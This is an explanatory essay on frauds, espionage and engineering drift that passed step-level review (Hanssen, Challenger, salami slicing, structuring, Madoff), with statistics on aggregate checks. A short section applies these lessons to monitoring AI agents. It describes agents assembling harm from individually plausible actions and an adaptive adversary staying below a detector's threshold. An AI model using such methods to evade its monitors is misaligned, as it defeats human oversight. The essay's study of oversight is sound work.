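# Fraud, espionage and intrusion built from innocuous steps, and their lessons for overseeing AI agents

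## What it means for a catastrophe to be built from steps that pass review

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, and later for Russia, in three separate periods between 1979 and his arrest in February 2001. In the last period he took most of his material from the FBI's case database, which he could reach from his FBI computer. He ran thousands of searches on it. Some brought up espionage investigations unrelated to his job. Others were for his own name, his home address and the spots where he left packages for his handlers. The system allowed the searches and could record who did what and when, but nobody looked at Hanssen's records. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI reviewed these audit trails only after someone had alleged wrongdoing.

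One odd search proves little, but thousands of them viewed together would have been hard to explain, and the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating. A reviewer can make a defensible judgment about each action even though the actions together amount to a disaster. This problem recurs in some of the largest frauds, spy cases and computer intrusions on record.

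### Four terms

Step-level review judges each action on its own. A login screen is one example, and a manager signing a single invoice is another. An aggregate check looks at the combined effect of many actions, such as a total, a balance, or a pattern over time. The FBI's database had access controls, which are step-level review. A regular audit of each user's searches would have been an aggregate check.

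In a 1985 letter offering the KGB a box of secret documents, Hanssen warned that they pointed to him "as a collection". *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), which quotes the letter, found that the bureau could not pick out employees who broke security rules repeatedly, even when the violations formed a pattern.

Independent verification means checking a claim against a source that the person or system under examination cannot alter or influence. The FBI's background reinvestigations in the 1990s fell well short of this. Investigators mainly interviewed references the employee had supplied, and they had no access to the employee's credit reports, personnel file or security file. Independence depends on who can alter the sources, not on how many of them agree, because one forger can produce ten documents that agree.

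A red flag is an observation that should prompt further inquiry but does not prove wrongdoing. Hanssen's only reinvestigation, in 1996, turned up several, and the FBI later conceded that it had left them unresolved. Innocent people can also raise red flags. During the hunt for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI became convinced that a CIA officer was guilty, partly because he sometimes behaved suspiciously, but later exonerated him.

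### How a harmful step gets through

A harmful step is *unreviewed* if nobody looked at it, *approved* if somebody looked and agreed, and *flagged and dismissed* if somebody objected and others overruled or ignored the objection. Hanssen's career includes all three. His database searches went unreviewed. In 1992 he broke into a senior colleague's computer and copied a classified document, then told his managers he had done it to demonstrate weak security, and they accepted his explanation. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, in part because no procedure required him to pass it on.

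The sections that follow sort every case by these three routes, for two reasons. First, somebody often did think a step looked wrong and said so, even though people often claim afterwards that each step looked innocent. Second, the routes need different remedies, because more checking does not help when a supervisor has already heard a warning and set it aside.

A separate matter is what allowed the step to pass. Five mechanisms account for most of the cases:

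- The step is too small to notice, as when a thief takes sums that nobody would bother to investigate and does so many times over.
- False records vouch for the step, so that a reviewer who compares one document with another finds agreement only because the same person controls both.
- Reviewers approve a scheme part by part, each of them answering a narrow question about one portion, and nobody answers for the whole.
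- The step lies within access that the organisation itself granted, which leaves the systems that control entry with no ground for refusing it.
- The step is indistinguishable from ordinary work on the information the reviewer has, as when an intruder uses the same administrative tools as the staff.

The reasons a step passes review can overlap. Hanssen's searches used authorised access, and they also resembled ordinary work because looking up cases is part of a counterintelligence agent's job. According to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, he usually gathered his material during a manager's normal routine, from papers that crossed his desk and conversations with colleagues.

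### Plans and drift

In some catastrophes, unlike Hanssen's spying, nobody knows what the steps add up to. The best-studied example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven on January 28, 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint sealed in the hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, came to accept such contact.

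Engineers raised the problem years before the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test, the joints opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. In January 1978 engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, wrote that a proper seal was mandatory to prevent leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A year later they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo, which makes this a step that was flagged and dismissed, in the terms used above.

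The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches of one ring burned away. No one considered the damage at any level of the safety review for the next mission. By March 1984 NASA had seen more erosion, and this time the matter reached the top-level Flight Readiness Review, the formal meeting that cleared each launch. Marshall based its case for flying on an analysis that put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a joint had held pressure with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches. That left a margin of 0.005 inches, provided the 0.090 estimate was right.

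On a space shuttle flight in April 1985, an O-ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, although a newer model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. Reviewers that July heard that a leak-testing procedure was to blame, but not that the damage had exceeded the prediction.

Reports also lost detail as they moved up to senior reviewers. After four joints showed problems on a January 1985 launch at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, Thiokol said in an 18-page briefing that low temperature had made leakage past the rings more likely. By the top-level review, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that left out temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, in part because of "redundancy", meaning the second ring would hold if the first failed. But Marshall had formally reclassified the joint in December 1982 because the second ring could not be relied on as a backup. Later in 1985, the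 joint came under a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with an open problem, which NASA waived six times in a row.

Hours before Challenger's final launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems or that the engineers still objected. The warning therefore counts as flagged and dismissed if we are asking about Thiokol's check, but as never reviewed if we are asking about the check at the top of NASA.

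The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studies how organisations break their own rules, at first thought calculating managers were guilty of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* (2025), she changed her mind after finding in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making such decisions and had consistently followed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she treated the launch as a mistake the organisation had produced through the normalization of deviance, the gradual change by which people come to treat departures from an expected standard as normal, each time for reasons that make sense to them. She wrote that engineers and managers together developed a view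 of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*).

In *System Effects* (2005), a later chapter on the same events, Vaughan explains why the evidence did not stop them. Some signals were mixed because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and its regularity looked like proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. Anomalies turned up on many parts on every mission, so the O-rings did not stand out then as they do now. Hindsight can therefore make a warning seem clearer than it was, which is a reason to judge a step by what people wrote and said at the time.

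Formal review did not correct the error either. The Flight Readiness Review was adversarial and open to all, but its members depended on the project groups for their engineering information, and each favourable assessment became the basis for the next. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was from the people responsible for oversight, even though everyone at NASA knew the problem existed. NASA had plenty of review but very little independent verification, because its internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge the assessments.

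Vaughan and the Commission differ over where the fault lay. The Commission put much of the blame on managers who kept problems to themselves, and the managers responsible retired early or were transferred by NASA. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after foam insulation struck its wing, and NASA had long accepted foam strikes too. The pattern returned after those managers had gone, which favours Vaughan's reading. It is not a clean test, though, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the Commission had called for.

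Drift and planning leave different traces. A planner usually works around a limit that someone else has set, and can monitor the people enforcing it, as Hanssen did when he searched for his own name. The drift at NASA changed the limit itself. As tests and flights confirmed damage to the rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. On Vaughan's account, an investigator would have found no culprit with a secret. Drift and planning can occur in the same case. Hanssen had a plan, while the colleagues and supervisors who repeatedly let security breaches pass without a written record were drifting.

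### Why the cases come up for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. The older cases are relevant because agents take large numbers of small, authorised actions under partial review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, but the company could not reconstruct the longer sequences that the actions in this sample formed. Human review of single steps can also be cursory. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers the case in which many individually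 plausible outputs together steer towards harm. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate software through its screens, places the facts that make an action harmful on different pages, so that no single page reveals the conflict.

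## Thefts too small to notice: salami slicing and the statistics of adding up

In salami slicing, a thief takes a small sum from each of many accounts or transactions. Each victim either doesn't notice the loss or decides it is too small to report. The thief then has to collect the money somewhere it can be spent, usually in an account under a false name or a company set up for the purpose.

Reviewing each transfer separately works poorly against salami slicing because each theft falls below the reviewer's threshold. The account that collects the money is easier to detect because it grows with every theft, but only if someone totals the transfers by destination.

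### The rounding-off story

In the best-known version, a bank programmer steals fractions of a cent. Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher, worked through the arithmetic in a 1989 manual issued by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs for investigators and prosecutors. With 2.6% interest, an account holding $15.86 grows to $16.27236. The bank records only whole cents, so the customer gets $16.27, leaving 0.236 cents. The next account comes to $436.39884 and rounds up to $436.40, a shortfall of 0.116 cents. An honest program carries these remainders from account to account and adjusts a customer's balance by a cent whenever they add up to more than a cent.

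The thief changes the program so that the leftovers from rounding down go to the thief's account, while the other customers still absorb the shortfalls from rounding up. In Parker's example of 18 accounts, the thief gains three cents. With 180,000 accounts, the gain would be $300 each time the program ran.

The 18 accounts add up to $3,379.91 with or without the theft. A bank that checks only whether its books balance will find nothing wrong, because the money has moved between accounts without leaving the bank. An aggregate check has to total something that the theft changes. The programmer's account held $111.31 and was due $2.89 in interest, so an extra $300 would be obvious to anyone who recalculated its interest. But Parker argued that nobody has a reason to pick that account out of 180,000, and that a careful thief would open it under a false name.

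Parker also wrote that nobody had reported a proven case. In *The first salami attack?*, the security writer Shostack asked readers for the earliest documented theft of this kind. The best answer he got was *Computer Capers* (1978), a book by the journalist Thomas Whiteside. Another reader had spent some time looking for a documented case and found none.

Whiteside's book is thin evidence. In the relevant passages, reprinted in *The Salami Technique* by the fact-checking site Snopes, Whiteside says only that computer criminals "might" round down. He then tells of a programmer at a mail-order company who sent the odd cents from sales commissions to an invented salesman called Zwana, a name chosen to come last in the alphabet. The scheme ran for three years, until the company decided, for publicity, to honour the first and last names on its list. Whiteside names neither the company nor the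 programmer.

In another of his stories, a bank embezzler took 20 or 30 cents at a time from 300 accounts, never more than three times a year from any one of them. That would have yielded at most $270 a year. In a third story, two programmers at a New York garment firm raised each colleague's tax withholding by two cents a week, or $1.04 a year, and credited the money to their own tax records, so the government paid it to them as a refund.

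So Whiteside shows little more than that people were telling the story by 1978. An earlier edition of the Office of Justice Programs manual defined "salami techniques" in its glossary, which suggests that the term spread well before there was evidence of the crime. The lack of proven cases doesn't show that nobody did it, since a successful scheme would go undetected. But the scheme yields little money for a crime that requires leaving incriminating code in an employer's system, and the thieves who did reach court took larger amounts at a time.

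### Cases that reached the courts

When a customer links a bank account to a new brokerage account, the broker sends a tiny deposit to confirm the details. Michael Largent, a 22-year-old Californian, wrote a program to collect these deposits. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Plumas Lake Man Charged with Computer Fraud* (2008), he opened or tried to open more than 58,000 accounts between November 2007 and May 2008, some of them in the names of cartoon characters. SC Magazine reported in *Californian indicted in $50,000 scam of E-Trade, Schwab.com* that the deposits ranged from one cent to $2. Largent obtained or tried to obtain over $50,000, an average of about 86 cents per account.

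The brokers' software sent each deposit automatically, so no one reviewed the individual steps. E\*TRADE and Charles Schwab still detected the scheme, and each independently reported it to law enforcement. Unlike most victims of salami slicing, each firm had paid thousands of the slices itself and could count them. Largent pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and was sentenced to 15 months in prison and $200,000 in restitution, according to Channel Daily News.

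In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a much larger case, in which no single victim could see the pattern. Its *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) alleged that unknown people, probably abroad, had charged over $10 million to more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards since at least 2006. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and the thieves generally charged each card only once. Customers who called the number on their statement reached a dead line or a recording. *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies*, published by Computerwoche, gave slightly different totals of 1.35 million cards and $9.5 million, or about $7 a card, and reported that victims left about 94% of the charges uncontested.

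The thieves also spread the charges across over a hundred invented merchants, each with a website, an office address and an owner whose identity they had stolen. Card processors examined and approved the merchants' applications, but most of the charges went unreviewed. The money then passed through the bank accounts of 16 companies on its way to Eastern Europe and Central Asia. At least 14 people in the United States had set up those companies after answering spam emails that offered work as a finance manager.

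Victims contested nearly 79,000 charges, 6% of the total, and more than 1,000 people complained to the FTC. In January 2009, fourteen months before the agency went to court, the Boston Globe's website ran a story about mysterious 25-cent charges from "Adele Services", one of the invented merchants. But a bank that refunded a disputed 25 cents resolved only that charge, and each merchant drew fewer than 800 disputes on average over about four years. The court froze the companies' assets. The FTC noted that its complaint was not a finding of guilt, and at that point it could not name the people in charge.

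In *Salami Fraud*, Kabay, who taught information security at Norwich University, describes a 1998 prosecution in Los Angeles of four men accused of fitting petrol pumps with chips that overstated the amount sold. The chips delivered the correct amount at exactly five and ten gallons, the quantities inspectors typically used, so the inspections missed the fraud. It came to light when drivers began to complain that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. Tank size provided an independent check because the accused men could not change it.

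In an earlier Florida case, prosecutors alleged that executives of a car-rental franchise had tampered with that same figure. Their billing program added five gallons to the recorded tank capacity of every car, so customers who returned a car without filling it paid for fuel that didn't exist. The overcharges ranged from $2 to $15 each and affected at least 47,000 customers between 1988 and 1991.

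Luck also helped expose some thefts. Willis Robinson reprogrammed a Taco Bell till in Maryland to record each $2.99 item as a one-cent sale, and kept the difference. According to Kabay, managers blamed the discrepancy on faulty equipment. Robinson had taken $3,600 by the time he bragged to colleagues and was caught. By contrast, Clifford Stoll of the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California investigated a 75-cent difference between two systems that billed for computer time. It led him to an intruder who had been altering the usage records, and eventually to a spy ring.

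### Why a total reveals what single items hide

A short calculation shows how much adding up helps. Suppose honest records contain random errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the typical size of an error. Suppose also that a thief takes 0.1s from every item. If s is $1, the thief takes ten cents each time.

A checker who looks at items one at a time might set an alarm at 3s, which would go off for 0.135% of honest items and 0.187% of skimmed ones. In a batch of 10,000, there would be about 14 alarms if everyone is honest and about 19 if the thief has skimmed every item. The first number typically varies by about four by chance, so the checker can barely tell the two batches apart.

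Over a batch of n items, the thefts are all in the same direction, so they add up to 0.1s × n. The random errors, each with standard deviation s, partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only s × √n. The total theft is therefore 0.1 × √n standard deviations, which reaches 3 at 900 items and 10 at 10,000. If s is $1, the thief has taken $1,000 after 10,000 items, from a total that would normally vary by about $100.

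The same theft is far harder to find when it touches only some of the records. If the thief skims 1% of items and the checker cannot tell which, the average loss falls to 0.001s per item, and the checker needs 9 million items before the total loss stands out by 3 standard deviations. Of those items, 90,000 are skimmed, and 900 of them would be enough if the checker could pick them out.

Better measurement does little to close that gap. Halving the random error reduces the number of records needed from 9 million to 2.25 million, while grouping the records by who received the money reduces it to 900 if the skimmed ones all lead to the same account. The thieves in the FTC case made this kind of grouping harder by using over a hundred merchants. Similarly, summing an AI user's activity across sessions depends on knowing which sessions belong to that user.

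Sorting creates more tests, and so more chances of a false alarm. A bank that checks 180,000 accounts separately at 3 standard deviations will flag about 240 honest ones. Raising the threshold to 5 brings the expected number of false alarms well below one, but the bank must then wait for 2,500 slices instead of 900.

### The running sum

A total covers a fixed period, but the checker doesn't know when a theft began. If it began in November, an annual total mixes two months of theft with ten months without any. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that avoids this problem, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM.

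The checker keeps a score, which starts at zero. To look for a theft of 0.1s per item, the checker takes each item's deviation x, measured in units of s and counted as positive in the direction of a loss, and applies this rule:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 0.1x − 0.005)

An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, h. The quantity 0.1x − 0.005 is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the item is with theft than without it. On honest records x averages zero, so the score tends to drift down by 0.005 per item and stays near the floor at zero. Skimming raises the average of x to 0.1, which makes the score drift up by 0.005 per item. Without the floor, years of honest records would push the score far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before a new theft could set off the alarm.

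Quality engineers use the same idea to spot a machine going out of adjustment. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the cumulative deviations stay close to zero for seven batches, then climb from the eighth, when the process average shifts upward.

The choice of h sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a process that the checker observes continuously. If the theft shifts the average by μ standard deviations, the average time between false alarms is (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1), and the average delay before detection is (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1). With μ at 0.1, the formulas give approximately these values for a checker who looks at items one by one:

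| Threshold h | Honest items between false alarms | Skimmed items before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,200 | 410 |
| 5 | 28,500 | 800 |
| 7 | 218,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 4.4 million | 1,800 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 is worthwhile for the checker, because it makes false alarms about 155 times rarer while letting the theft run a little over twice as long. George Moustakides proved that no other rule can improve on CUSUM's worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms (recounted in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*). His proof requires the checker to know in advance how large the shift will be, which is a strong assumption in a real fraud.

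### A thief who knows about the check

So far the thief has taken 0.1s per item regardless of what the checker does. A thief who knows that someone totals the records can take less from each transaction as the number of transactions grows.

Suppose the thief limits the total to s × √n, one standard deviation of the honest total. The chance of triggering an alarm set at 3 standard deviations then rises from 0.135% to 2.3%, a risk that many thieves would accept. If s is $1, the thief can take $100 from 10,000 transactions (one cent each) or $1,000 from a million (a tenth of a cent each), so a hundred times as many transactions yield only ten times as much money. If the checker looked only at single items, a thief taking ten cents a time could collect $1,000 from the smaller batch and $100,000 from the larger. An aggregate check therefore still allows some theft, but removes most of the profit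 from doing it on a large scale.

The running sum has a similar limit. In the 2025 paper, Ramtin and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the checker's average interval between false alarms. If that interval is a million items, a thief who takes a thousandth of s each time will go undetected for about 563,000 items on average and take 563s in total, while one who takes 0.1s each time will go undetected for about 1,500 items and take 150s. The most that any such thief can take before detection grows with the square root of the interval, so a checker who accepts four times as many false alarms halves that amount.

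Stealth affects the delay before detection more than it affects the loss. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms when the theft is of fixed size. It grows in proportion to that interval when the thief adapts, so a real alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) prove that the same thing can happen when the data arrive one item at a time. The checker has almost no chance of catching an adaptive thief promptly, but the loss is limited because the thief can take only a little.

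### When the assumptions fail

These results depend on the errors being independent, meaning that one item's error doesn't help predict the next. Real errors often share a cause, such as warm weather that expands all the fuel a station sells that day. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the random part of the total grows almost as fast as the theft, and 10,000 skimmed items stand out by 1 standard deviation instead of 10. Checking more items won't help, because the figure never rises above 1.

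A checker who wrongly assumes independence has the opposite problem of too many false alarms. For the same 10,000 items, an alarm set at a calculated 3 standard deviations would really be at 0.3, and it would go off for 38% of honest batches. People soon stop investigating alarms that are wrong this often.

The checker also has to know what honest records look like. If the only guide is a sample of 900 earlier items, the uncertainty in that sample keeps the theft from standing out by more than 3 standard deviations, no matter how many new items come in. The problem is worse if the theft began before the checker took the sample, because the baseline then includes the skimming. The Florida rental company allegedly inflated its fuel bills from 1988, so an auditor who compared 1990 with 1989 would have seen no change. Engineers at NASA similarly came to expect O-ring damage on a normal flight.

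Thieves can also manipulate the statistics used to detect them. Banks track the share of a company's debits that are returned as unauthorised, and treat a high rate as a warning sign. Theodore Sapperstein, from Maryland, took part in a scheme that debited strangers' bank accounts through shell companies and caused over $1.5 million in losses. The conspirators added very small "micro debits" to lower the shell companies' return rates, as Legal Newsline reported in *Maryland man sentenced for role in $1.5M nationwide bank fraud scheme*. For example, if victims send back 200 of 1,000 debits, the return rate is 20%, but adding 9,000 debits that nobody sends back lowers it to 2%. Sapperstein received 30 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland.

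In a larger case, Jeremy Briley, a broker who found payment processors for sham merchants, received a three-year sentence in July 2026. The merchants made or attempted $14 million in unauthorised debits. Briley arranged for a processor to manipulate the return rates that banks relied on, according to the Justice Department's *Oregon Payment Processing Broker Sentenced for $14 Million Dollar Wire Fraud Scheme* (2026). In both schemes, the banks checked an aggregate number that the people under scrutiny could change, and they had no independent way to verify it. A raw count of returned debits would have been harder to dilute than a rate.

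### Making the slicing itself a crime

Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. In the United States, for example, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, so a customer who wants to avoid the report can deposit $9,500 at a time. Banks must also add together the cash they know one person has deposited in a single business day, but a customer can get around this by spreading the deposits over several days.

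Since 1986, federal law has therefore treated "structuring" as an offence in its own right. Anyone who splits up transactions to evade the report can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases, even if the money is entirely legal. The crime consists of the pattern of transactions and the purpose behind it, so each deposit may be unobjectionable by itself.

The difficult question has been what prosecutors must prove about purpose. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court considered the case of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that the person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

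Prosecutors can use the law against structuring to convict people whose other wrongdoing they cannot prosecute. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, was paying a man to keep quiet about sexual abuse that Hastert had committed decades earlier as a school wrestling coach. When his bank asked about a series of $50,000 withdrawals, Hastert switched to amounts under $10,000 and took out $952,000 that way. It was too late to prosecute the abuse, but he pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015 and received a 15-month sentence.

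It has also caught people who had done nothing else wrong. Terry Dehko, who ran a grocery shop in Michigan, made frequent small deposits because his insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from the shop's account without charging him with a crime. The same year it took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who owned a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits small because her mother had told her this saved the bank paperwork. Both eventually got their money back.

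In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, found similar mistakes across a sample of structuring investigations. The money was legal in 91% of the cases where its source could be established, and investigators had generally interviewed the owners only after seizing their funds. The IRS had been treating a run of deposits just under $10,000 as proof of wrongdoing rather than as a reason to investigate. The agency had already announced in 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money in such cases except in exceptional circumstances. In 2019 Congress passed a stricter limit, which allows the IRS to seize structured funds only if they came from an illegal source or if the owner split them up to conceal some other crime.

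## False records checked only against other false records: the Madoff fraud

Adding up records exposes a theft only if the thief does not control the records, and Bernard Madoff controlled nearly all of his. He ran a respected Wall Street firm that traded shares with other brokers. He also managed money for private clients, but the share and option trades he claimed to make for them were fictitious. Between 1992 and 2006, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carried out five reviews that involved this client business. None of them found the fraud, which ended only when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

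In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays investors with other investors' money and calls it profit. Suppose 100 people hand over $1 million each, and a year later the operator sends each a statement showing $1.1 million. Two of them withdraw everything, and the operator pays them $2.2 million out of the original $100 million. The other 98 believe they own $107.8 million together, but only $97.8 million is left. The gap grows with every year of invented profit, and it stays hidden as long as few people withdraw their money at the same time.

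According to Fortune (2018), Madoff used his clients' cash to pay other clients' withdrawals, support his failing trading business and enrich himself and his inner circle. Irving Picard, the lawyer appointed to recover the money, says in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* that the fraud spanned decades and that customers lost about $20 billion. The $50 billion figure that senators quoted in 2009 included profits that existed only on paper.

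### The strategy and the paperwork

Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", a well-known way of limiting risk, with shares from the S&P 100 index of large American companies. The manager buys a basket of these shares and put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level. The manager also sells call options, which means giving up any gain above a higher level. For example, an investor with $100 in shares might limit both the month's loss and the month's gain to $3, with the income from the calls covering much of the cost of the puts.

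This strategy reduces an investor's losses when the market falls but doesn't eliminate them. Madoff reported steady gains through good and bad markets. To earn them honestly, he would have had to move from shares into Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, before nearly every fall.

His staff could produce that timing easily because they chose the trades afterwards. Frank DiPascali, who ran the operation day to day, admitted when he pleaded guilty in 2009 that he had invented the trades using historical prices. Someone who already knows that a share cost $50 on the 10th and $53 on the 20th can record a purchase on the 10th and a sale on the 20th. The staff then produced matching statements and trade confirmations, and faked reports from the central depository to show auditors and examiners.

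Madoff's firm was also the custodian, supposedly holding clients' shares as well as trading them, so clients had no statement from a separate bank to compare with the firm's. The audit didn't give them a reliable check either. Two of the complaints to the SEC questioned whether Madoff's auditor was independent, and neither team of examiners that received them investigated this properly.

### Six complaints

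H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. His office's report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), is more than 450 pages long. In his summary for the Senate, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he counted six substantive complaints, along with two press articles from 2001 that questioned Madoff's returns.

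| Date | Source | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff | A firm was selling "100%" safe investments, and the SEC learned that it placed all the money through Madoff |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment professional in Boston | Madoff's returns were impossible; the last version listed about 30 red flags |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could duplicate the returns, which had not followed the market for over ten years |
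| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC examiners found at another firm | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff might be running a massive scheme; the investor had withdrawn over $5 million |
| December 2006 and March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's assets with his firm's; the second letter added that he kept two sets of records |

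Markopolos could make his best argument without access to Madoff's books. The strategy required enough put options to protect the whole basket of shares, and each contract on the S&P 100 covers 100 times the value of the index. The index stood at about 570 in early 2005, so one contract protected about $57,000 of shares, and a manager with $10 billion would have needed about 175,000 puts and as many calls. Anyone can look up how many contracts exist. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that Markopolos told Congress Madoff's claimed positions were several times larger than the entire exchange-traded market. He had taken four hours to see that something was wrong, according to The Washington Times (2009).

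Madoff could reply that he bought the options privately from banks. In the emails found in 2004, the firm's employees had already considered that possibility and found it inconceivable that anyone would take on the enormous risk of selling him such options on that scale.

Several other private firms looked at Madoff, disbelieved him and did not invest. Kotz found that they relied on the same red flags the SEC later considered and dismissed, and they had no legal power to demand information. Their decision was also easier, because a firm that merely doubts a manager can invest elsewhere, whereas the SEC needs evidence before it can accuse anyone. The warning signs did not persuade everyone, and many professional investors looked at the same returns and gave Madoff their clients' money.

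### What the SEC asked, and whom

The 1992 case concerned Avellino & Bienes, the associate in the first complaint. An SEC attorney later recalled that it began with a customer's call or letter about notes promising high returns, and with doubt about whether the sellers had registered with the agency (SEC Office of Inspector General's *Memorandum of Interview*). The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme and made sure that the firm's customers got their money back. Kotz found that the staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff could have funded the repayment with money from his other clients, which is how Ponzi schemes pay investors.

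The agency also examined Madoff's own firm. According to the SEC's examination report, examiners asked him for three months of the associate's account statements and tried to verify that, at one month-end, he was keeping the securities properly separate from his own. This meant comparing the statements with records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central account of how many shares each brokerage firm holds. But the examiners got the DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that asking DTC directly would have exposed the fraud that year.

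The next examination began in Washington more than a decade later. The SEC did not act on the hedge fund manager's complaint of May 2003 for about six months, until a separate tip suggested that Madoff was front-running. A front-running broker sees a customer's large order coming and buys first, to profit when the order moves the price. Madoff's legitimate business handled other brokers' orders, so front-running could have explained his steady gains. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which outside experts prepared, found that the team focused on front-running because that was its area of expertise. The written plan left out the doubts about whether Madoff traded at all.

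In December 2003 the Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body, for independent data on Madoff's trades. The team never sent the letter, reasoning that the data would take too long to review. Managers then moved the examiners to a project on mutual funds, and the examiners never returned to Madoff or wrote up their findings.

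Meanwhile, the emails from 2004 prompted the SEC's New York office to prepare its own examination, which it began about eight months after finding them. It too focused on front-running, and it also looked at whether Madoff was steering winning trades to favoured accounts. Neither office knew about the other's work until May 2005, when Madoff told the New York examiners that their colleagues in Washington already had the information they wanted.

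Madoff changed his story several times. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, which would have resolved the options problem. But the team had obtained trade confirmations from his firm for January 2005, and these false records contradicted him by showing trades in index options.

The team made one outside inquiry. In May 2005 an assistant director asked Barclays, which Madoff had named as the bank that cleared his London trades, for details of all trading on behalf of certain funds that invested with him. Barclays answered that Madoff had recently opened an account but the account had no recent transactions. It also mentioned a British affiliate that did business with one of his companies. The assistant director assumed the trades had gone through a foreign broker and did not contact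 the affiliate. The examiners working on the case later said they had not seen the reply.

When those examiners asked to visit the funds, their supervisor refused, apparently because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. The team concluded in June 2005 that Madoff was not front-running. One examiner noted that Madoff's timing was "excellent (buy low & sell high)" and suspected he had good connections in Europe. An examiner would also expect to see excellent timing if someone had chosen the trades after the prices were known.

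Markopolos's 2005 submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, prompted the last review, by the SEC's enforcement division. According to Kotz, the staff doubted the complaint almost immediately and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether funds had told their investors enough about him.

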